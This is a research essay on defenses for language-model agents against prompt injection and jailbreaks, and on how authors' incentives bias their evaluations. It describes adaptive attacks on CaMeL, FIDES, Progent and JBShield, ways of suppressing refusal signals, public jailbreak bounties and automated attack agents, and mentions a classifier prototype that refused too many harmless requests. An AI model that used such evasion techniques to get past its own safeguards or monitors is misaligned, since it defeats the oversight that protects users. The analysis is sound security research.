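*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the planning model choose one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes a whole program in advance. FIDES tags data much as CaMeL does and, as in Willison's two-model pattern, shows the planning model only a label in place of untrusted text. If the model opens the text, FIDES treats its later decisions as untrusted, and the policy can block any that would have serious consequences. In the mailbox example, the agent could not send out the invoices after reading the stranger's line.

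The guarantee is a property called explicit secrecy. If two versions of the agent's data differ only in what is secret, applying the same series of steps to both must give results that look the same to anyone who can see only public data.

Costa and colleagues explicitly excluded from the property anything an observer can infer from which steps the agent takes, from timing, or from the size of network traffic. They explained that a stronger guarantee would essentially forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

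Debenedetti's team demonstrated one indirect leak against CaMeL, but Garby's team later found another in CaMeL's interpreter. Costa's team defined the limits of its defense more precisely. That precision seems to come from training in information flow, a branch of computer security, rather than from experience attacking classifiers.

The FIDES team's experiments were less impressive than their theory. They ran a single fixed attack from AgentDojo, which succeeded 152 times against an agent with no defense and, by the team's count, never against FIDES with its policies on. But the team marked a field as untrusted only if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company would have no list of the fields that attacks will use, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

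AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa's team discounted them after inspecting them. One of the team's reasons for discounting results was that the policy had allowed the action. A user would still regard that as a failure if the action was harmful.

The FIDES paper is precise, but its introduction highlights a flattering comparison. It says FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent was also working under policy checks. Without checks, the basic agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across AgentDojo's four groups, compared with 50% for FIDES with checks.

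### Progent's attacks on its own policy writer

In Progent, a language model writes the list of permitted tool calls and proposes changes to it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, added a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare the calls the current rules allow, A(P), with those the new rules would allow, A(P′). The change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

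Any change that adds a permission needs approval, so an attacker who fools the model cannot expand the agent's powers unnoticed.

The team excluded attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires, such as persuading an agent to book the attacker's hotel instead of another legitimate one. It also excluded attacks that only change what the agent writes, and acknowledged that users may approve the wrong things. It dropped two of AgentDojo's attacks from its tests for these reasons and described the change in an appendix.

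In the main test, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The researchers then attacked the model that writes the rules, trying to make it propose permissions the attacker needed. Two of their attacks added fixed wording to an injection, and the third used an automated tool that several of them had helped to build. They reported that the success rate rose only marginally, but gave the results only as a chart. The small outside test by Narisetty and colleagues also found no clear increase.

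In all these tests, the researchers assumed a careless user who approves every request. This assumption is harsh, but it also removes Progent's guarantee, because every proposed permission takes effect. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well a language model wrote the rules. With human review the rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues at Berkeley assumed the reviewer would recognize and reject a malicious address.

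Costa's team, which built FIDES, also had members with attack experience but reported no adaptive attacks. The difference may come from the designs. Progent relies on a model's judgment to write its policies, which gives an attacker an obvious target. FIDES enforces human-written policies, so the team may have seen less to gain from testing reworded injections.

### Authors and designs compared

The table counts a team as attack-experienced if any member qualifies. Filling the right-hand cell of the lower row required two designs from earlier sections: Willison's two-model pattern and Randori, which Garby and two other programming-language researchers built.

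| | Model-level defense | System-level defense |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack-experienced author** | SecAlign, Meta SecAlign, Circuit Breakers and DataSentinel reported low success rates that later attacks overturned. StruQ's authors, Jain and colleagues, and the Gemini team published attacks that worked. | The authors of CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all named kinds of attack that their designs do not stop. |
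| **None evident** | The authors of Spotlighting and PromptGuard tested against fixed attacks. | Willison and Garby's team both described specific ways their designs could fail. |

The papers proposing the five system-level designs all named specific weaknesses, whether or not their authors had attack experience. Counting only first authors would move FIDES and Progent to the lower row but would not change this pattern. Researchers with attack experience who proposed model-level defenses varied more, from calling their method "attack-agnostic" to stating that training would not make Gemini immune. Specific caveats are therefore more closely associated with the type of design than with the type of author, which counts against the third premise.

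The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between CaMeL and the Gemini report, which appeared two months apart and share four authors: Hayes, Shumailov, Chongyang Shi and Andreas Terzis. CaMeL lists misleading text, side channels and tired users as remaining dangers. The Gemini report says only that training might give some protection against unknown attacks, and that nobody could measure how much. Both papers are cautious, but only CaMeL's fixed rules let the researchers work out in advance what would get through. Experience may have made them willing to admit weaknesses in both papers, but the design determined how specific they could be.

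### Training, timing and money

Training in computer security could explain the caveats nearly as well as the designs do. Narisetty and colleagues trace FIDES and Progent to ideas from the 1970s. One is Kenneth Biba's rule that a program which has read untrusted data must not alter trusted data. Another is the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires. Security engineers learn to say whom they are defending against before they claim anything. They are also the people most likely to build system-level defenses, so these papers can't show whether the training or the design matters more. But training doesn't guarantee caution, since Wagner had worked on systems security long before SecAlign, whose abstract claimed robustness against attacks that nobody had invented yet.

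Later authors also had more failures to learn from. CaMeL, Progent, FIDES and the Gemini report all appeared between March and May 2025, after the attack on Circuit Breakers but before Nasr's team broke twelve defenses that October. Meta SecAlign had the same history available in July and still tested less strictly than Google had. The effect of time is easier to see within a single paper, Progent, whose current version cites sources from May and July 2025 for two of its three adaptive attacks. The team therefore probably added those tests after first posting the paper in April.

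Money for human testers explains little here. The CaMeL, FIDES and Progent teams reported no tests with recruited attackers. Google's team found its first successful injections by hand but turned to automated attacks because manual testing could not keep up with new versions of Gemini. The automated attacks Actor-Critic and beam search produced a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 for less than $10, which a university could easily afford. A large company still has other advantages, including staff who can repeat the tests on every new model.

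A paper's purpose may affect its caution more than financial interest does. Jain's team set out to test standard methods and wrote that it was not developing new ones. Google's report is mainly about how to evaluate a model, although Google had a product to protect. Neither paper's value depended on showing that a new defense worked. This distinguishes them from SecAlign and Circuit Breakers better than attack experience does, since all four teams had attack experience.

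A handful of papers can't settle the question. The papers on the five system-level designs all name specific weaknesses, but even if they were a random sample, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that more than 55% of such papers do. They aren't a random sample, and two are in the table because earlier sections had already discussed them. For a firmer answer, someone could remove the authors' names from a much larger set of defense papers and have outsiders score the tests and caveats separately. Comparing papers by the same researchers before and after their first published attack would help separate what they learned by attacking from the habits they already had.

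## What authors gain from a favorable result

A paper that proposes a defense has to show that the defense works. Authors who break their own defense may be left with only a negative result after months of work, when less thorough testing would have left them with a paper. This incentive can affect what gets published even when every author is honest.

### When it pays to look for your own mistakes

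Suppose a paper is worth V to its author if the defense appears to hold. The defense has a flaw with probability q, and a serious search, which costs c, would find it. An author who finds the flaw can still publish something, worth v. If the author doesn't search, someone else exposes the flaw with probability r, which costs the author L in reputation. Comparing the two choices, the search pays only if

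q(v + rL − V) > c

This calculation leaves out honesty and curiosity, which motivate many researchers. But even if the search took no effort, authors would gain from it only when v + rL is larger than V, so making tests easier to run doesn't solve the problem on its own.

An expert can often search for a successful attack quickly. In 2020 Carlini recorded his screen while he broke a defense that a leading security conference had accepted. The session, *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, lasted two and a half hours. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) reports that the study of thirteen image defenses took four researchers two months, which is less than three weeks of one person's time per defense. With language models, Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. A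 newcomer would need more time, but probably no more than it took to build the defense.

V is large because conferences, prize committees and customers all reward a defense that appears to work. Reviewers usually see a new defense in a table beside older ones, where the lowest attack success rate looks best. An honest author can lose out in that comparison. StruQ reported an attack that broke its own defense 58% of the time, and it then became the weaker baseline in the SecAlign paper. SecAlign's claims later held up much less well than StruQ's.

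A favorable result can also earn money directly. InstaHide, a method meant to let companies train models on private data without exposing it, won a $50,000 second prize, according to Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*. The competition drew 208 proposals from 26 countries. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, called the award "a grave error". Zou and Kolter, who proposed Circuit Breakers, also co-founded Gray Swan, the security firm that tested Claude Opus 4.5, so they have a commercial interest in both defenses and attacks.

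Companies sometimes gain from publishing an unflattering result. Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 63% of cases within a hundred attempts, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates of up to 92% for competing models. Anthropic could publish the 63% figure because it was still the best in the comparison, an option that a researcher who proposes a single defense seldom has.

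### A defense broken three times

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security, accepted a paper reporting impossible results for an image defense. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, explains how a reviewer could have noticed this without running any code.

The paper reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray, because every pixel is within 0.5 of gray. A classifier given the same gray square every time can be right about one time in ten. The paper also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one, but accuracy under the strongest attack can't be higher than accuracy without one, because an attacker can always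 leave the image alone. A defense accepted the year before included a graph of pixel changes of up to 2.5 on the same scale, where the largest possible change is 1.

The 2024 results came from a bug in the authors' test code. Carlini changed one line and accuracy fell to zero. When he told the authors, they replied that their code release had been incomplete and sent a version with a new component that the paper didn't mention. They said they had left it out for lack of space and that it wasn't fundamental to the method. Carlini pointed out that if the defense failed without the component, the paper should have described it. He then broke the new version, again by changing one line.

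The authors replied that this version needed another correction, but for six weeks they did not provide code or a description. Carlini emailed them six times and asked the conference's program chairs for help, without success. After he published his account, the authors sent a third version with about 300 lines of changes, which he also broke by disabling one line.

This account gives one side of a dispute, although anyone with the code can check the breaks. It shows how incentives change once a conference has accepted a paper. The authors already had most of V, and another repair would hurt them less than admitting that the defense didn't work. Each repair also gave Carlini a new defense to study. He had to do that work himself because the reviewers were volunteers, and he suspected they were overworked or unqualified for it.

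He was also surprised to have so little competition. He estimated that hundreds or thousands of people could break such defenses, but said few try. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next image defense at a major security conference before he did. If he is right that few people try, r is low for most authors, who can reasonably expect nobody to check.

### Whether attack researchers have more to lose

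An attack researcher who proposes a defense should have more reason to search for ways to break it. The search takes them less effort because they have the skills and often the code. Other researchers are more likely to test a defense by someone famous, which raises r. An attack researcher also knows how to turn a broken defense into a good paper, which raises v.

Researchers can also win awards for attacks. USENIX (2021), an association that runs a major security conference, announced a $60,000 second prize for Carlini's paper on poisoning the data that some models learn from. That is more than InstaHide's inventors won for a defense. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, who all later co-wrote CaMeL, were runners-up for a distinguished paper award in 2024 for an attack on image classifiers, according to Carlini's list of publications.

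The rewards were less obvious when Carlini started. He recalls in a retrospective that reviewers of his best-known attack paper, which he wrote with Wagner, complained of "limited novelty" and saw no clear reason to study the security of machine learning at all. In *Why I attack* (2024), he writes that he does this work because he enjoys solving puzzles, and he doesn't claim a noble motive. Someone who enjoys breaking things may test their own defense thoroughly even when, by the calculation above, it isn't worth the effort.

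The weak part of the argument is L, the harm to a famous attacker's reputation when someone breaks their defense. The history of image defenses doesn't show much of this harm. Other researchers broke or weakened defenses by Papernot, Goodfellow and Kurakin, and all three went on to help write the field's standard guide to evaluation. Wagner remained a leading figure after attackers broke StruQ and SecAlign. These researchers may have suffered in ways that outsiders can't see. But researchers in this field expect most defenses to fail, so a failure may not count heavily against anyone. If so, fear of embarrassment is a weak reason to test harder.

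### Who tests whom

Five of CaMeL's ten authors (Carlini, Hayes, Shumailov, Terzis and Tramèr) were also among the fourteen people who wrote the October 2025 study that broke twelve language-model defenses. None of the twelve was a system-level design like CaMeL. By then Shumailov worked at AI Sequrity Company, a business in this field. A suspicious reader could conclude that the five had set out to discredit alternatives to their own kind of defense.

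The choice of targets doesn't support that reading. Nasr's team attacked the work of its own members, their employer and their former collaborators:

| System | Connection to Nasr's team | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Chawin Sitawarin, a main contributor to the attacks, co-wrote it | 100% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Schulhoff, another main contributor, wrote the tutorial on it | 95% |
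| Circuit Breakers | Zou and Kolter had developed GCG with Carlini and Nasr | 100% |
| Model Armor | A Google product, and six of the team worked at Google DeepMind | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense | At least seven of the team had co-written Google's report on training Gemini against injections | 100% |
| CaMeL | Five of the team co-wrote it | Not tested |

Schulhoff helped organize the human competition in which participants submitted 178 successful attacks against prompt sandwiching. The Gemini result is just as awkward for Google, which had trained the model to resist such attacks, because the search typically needed only 13 queries to succeed. Other groups have also broken StruQ and Circuit Breakers. There is little reason to suspect the team exaggerated its results.

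If the authors' interests had any effect, it was on which defenses they left out. In an appendix, Nasr and colleagues explain that they skipped CaMeL and similar designs because their attack was "guaranteed to fail in most of the selected scenarios". The explanation is technically sound, since these designs fix their plans before processing injected text, and they gave the same reason for skipping IPIGuard, which came from an unrelated group. They also wrote that such defenses suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness.

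But the explanation covers only one kind of attack. The team could also have corrupted values within the plan, looked for harmful actions that the policies allowed, or asked people to approve misleading requests. It recommended testing these defenses on tasks where the plan depends on untrusted data, but didn't do so. Several of CaMeL's authors have since attacked it in settings with screens or multiple agents, but those tests didn't include policies.

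*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defenses, partly fills the gap. It tests ten defenses, some of them system-level, against an automated adaptive attacker. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten kept the success rate of a fixed attack near zero. The adaptive attacker raised the rate for four of those five, but not for Progent. The paper concludes that some defenses do protect against adaptive attacks, especially those built on system-level principles. This fits what CaMeL's designers would have predicted, but the result is for one older model, and Progent's success doesn't show how CaMeL would do.

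### Candor or an excuse

The caveats in papers on system-level defenses have so far counted in their authors' favor, but a critic could object that they limit what counts as a failure. If the threat model excludes misleading text, side channels and careless users, attacks of those kinds don't count against the defense. On this view, CaMeL's list of remaining dangers is a way to avoid reporting failures.

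The objection has some force, because excluded attacks harm a defense's users as much as any others. But every security claim has to exclude something, and one that excludes nothing, like the "attack-agnostic" claim in Circuit Breakers, is too broad.

A reader can check whether an exclusion is candid or an excuse by counting every excluded case as a failure of the defense and seeing how much the headline result changes. The exclusion is candid if the author set it before seeing the results and published enough information for this recount. It benefits the author more than the reader if the author chose it to leave out attacks that had already worked, or if nobody can tell how many cases it removed.

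CaMeL does fairly well on this test. Its rule that the user's request is trusted follows from the design, and a reader can add the forged payment file back as a successful attack. Its exclusion of misleading text is harder to assess because CaMeL doesn't report how often a hostile document distorts a summary. Progent identifies the two AgentDojo attacks it dropped and explains why, but a reader can't recalculate the average without knowing how often those attacks would have succeeded. FIDES does worse on timing because it discounted three successful attacks only after inspecting them, but it reports all three, so a reader can add them back.

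The image defense that Carlini broke three times fails completely. Its authors changed it after each of the first two breaks and treated the changes as if they had always been part of it.

The same test applies to attackers. Nasr's team explained why it left out CaMeL but gave no results for it. The study therefore supports strong conclusions about the model-level defenses in its sample, but it can't show whether system-level designs are better.

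### Breaking one defense to propose another

An author who finds a flaw and can repair it loses little by publishing both, which may be why so many papers combine an attack with a new defense. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, presented CaMeL's weakness across several agents along with their solution, multi-CaMeL. Publishing both together encourages people to look for flaws, but they may not examine the new defense as closely as the original.

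In May 2026, Derya and Sunar published an attack on JBShield, a detector that reads a language model's internal representations and gives each prompt two scores, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak. It blocks a prompt only if both scores are high, so an attacker needs to lower only one. The JBShield paper had reported a 0% success rate for a version of GCG meant to weaken the harmful-content signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal. Derya and Sunar also lowered the harmful-content score, but they suppressed the model's tendency to refuse at the same time, and reported a success rate of up to 53.4%.

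Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), takes 15 measurements from three layers of the model and the last five tokens of the prompt. It compares them with the usual patterns for harmless prompts and for openly harmful ones, which the model should refuse by itself. A prompt that resembles neither is probably a disguised attack, so RTV blocks it. RTV caught all 164 prompts made to beat JBShield.

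Derya and Sunar knew this was an easy test, because nobody had designed those prompts to beat RTV. So they wrote two new attacks with full knowledge of RTV and allowed up to 600 search steps per prompt. The better attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many steps on average as the attack on JBShield. Most authors don't try to test their own defenses nearly this strictly.

It still has a possible error at its center. To help a prompt escape detection, the attack tries to minimize a total that includes the penalty

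λ / (d² + ε)

Here d is the prompt's distance from typical harmless prompts, λ sets the penalty's weight, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty shrinks as d grows, so minimizing it would push the prompt away from harmless ones and make it easier to catch, although Derya and Sunar say the penalty draws the prompt toward them. They tried five weights from 0.1 to 5.0 on 20 prompts, and the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the penalty was hindering the attack.

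This may be only a misprint. The sign of another term in their formulas also looks reversed, yet the attack on JBShield that used that term clearly worked. They plan to release their code after peer review, which should show whether it is a misprint. Even if the code is right, the best weight was the smallest they tried, so they should have tried smaller ones.

The comparison between 53.4% and 7% is also slightly uneven. The 53.4% is a share of the 88 prompts for which the search produced a candidate attack, and it drops to 47% as a share of all 100 requests. The 7% appears to cover all 100 requests in its test.

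An attacker may be able to get past RTV without targeting it. RTV missed 42% of the plain-language jailbreaks written by PAIR, an older automated attack, while JBShield missed 23%. Not every missed prompt will produce a harmful answer, but PAIR could well be a more serious threat than the attack that reached 7%. Derya and Sunar report this result and list it among their limitations, along with having tested only one model. They tested their own work seriously, but their abstract gives only the more favorable 7% figure.

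### How large the bias might be

Nobody has measured how much authors' interests distort tests of language-model defenses. The closest well-studied case may be psychotherapy, where researchers often test a therapy they invented or practice. Psychologists call a researcher's preference for a therapy "researcher allegiance". *Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 earlier meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance and the results of their trials.

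A correlation of that size is moderate. If half of all trials were run by researchers who favored the therapy, and half had above-average results, about 63% of the trials run by those researchers would have above-average results, compared with 37% of the others. Part of the correlation could reflect something other than bias, since researchers may come to prefer therapies that work. The estimate also varied with whether the meta-analysts believed in allegiance bias.

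The comparison with psychotherapy is only an analogy, and the correlation can't be converted into percentage points of attack success. The bias could easily be larger for defenses. Therapists can't choose which patients recover, but researchers testing their own defense choose the attacks, and they can report a success rate near zero if they omit the one that works. The psychotherapy correlation does show that a preference can accompany noticeably better results in a field where researchers compare treatments under formal protocols.

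### Paying strangers to attack

One remedy is to give outsiders a reason to look for flaws. Anthropic did this with Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of detectors that screen users' questions and its models' answers. The company trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task over two months, and none succeeded.

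Anthropic's prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the company built a lighter version that increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025 it invited the public to try to jailbreak this version on eight questions. In roughly a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four succeeded on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic announced the result and paid $55,000, or about $15 per hour of attack.

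The first round produced an impressive claim, but about a system nobody would want to use. The second round was more informative because Anthropic tested a version closer to a real product and reported that people had broken it. Attackers had to meet a demanding standard, getting answers to all eight questions, but the test was still much harder on the defense than a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

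Public challenges can show that a defense has a flaw, but they are a poor measure of how often it fails. In the competition run by Nasr's team, contestants attacked an agent on the same task with and without the detector PromptGuard. On five of the six models, a larger share of attempts succeeded with the detector than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without. A filter that only blocks text shouldn't help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted an attack that had worked. A low rate in such a contest could be equally misleading.

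Money is also a limit. Anthropic could afford two rounds, and Nasr's team had $20,000 in prizes. A university group can't afford that for every paper, and an obscure defense might not attract skilled attackers at any price.

### Automated attackers

Software that breaks defenses without expert help would make testing easier for authors and outside checks more likely. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how close language models were to doing this by giving AI agents the code of published image defenses and asking them to break the defenses. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defenses written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those from real research projects.

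Testing only on the easier exercises would have been misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75% on them and the newer Claude Opus 4 scored 79%, but on the real defenses Sonnet broke only 13% and Opus 4 broke 30%. Research code is often messy, and an agent has to understand it before it can attack.

There appears to be no 2026 score. In March 2026, the newest model on the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents have become much better at programming since that model's release, so the 37% score probably understates what they can do now.

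Results on language models point the same way. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had AI agents repeatedly write and improve attack algorithms. The resulting attacks beat more than 30 existing methods on tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection, and also worked on models and tasks they hadn't been developed for. The agents didn't invent a fundamentally new kind of attack. The algorithms need white-box access, but an author who has just trained a defended model has it and could run such a search before submitting the paper. If SecAlign's authors had been able to do this, they might have discovered that GCG stalled early because of a fault in the attack.

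Authors still have an incentive to stop early when the attack is automated. They can choose a small budget or an old version of the tool. If every reviewer expects the same automated attack, authors will start designing defenses to beat it, and it will gradually become another static benchmark. Nasr and colleagues warned against treating their own attacks as a target for this reason. A conference could avoid part of the problem by running the attacker itself on submitted code, with a budget the authors don't control. The conference would need working code from every author, which the 2024 symposium did not have when it accepted the defense Carlini broke.
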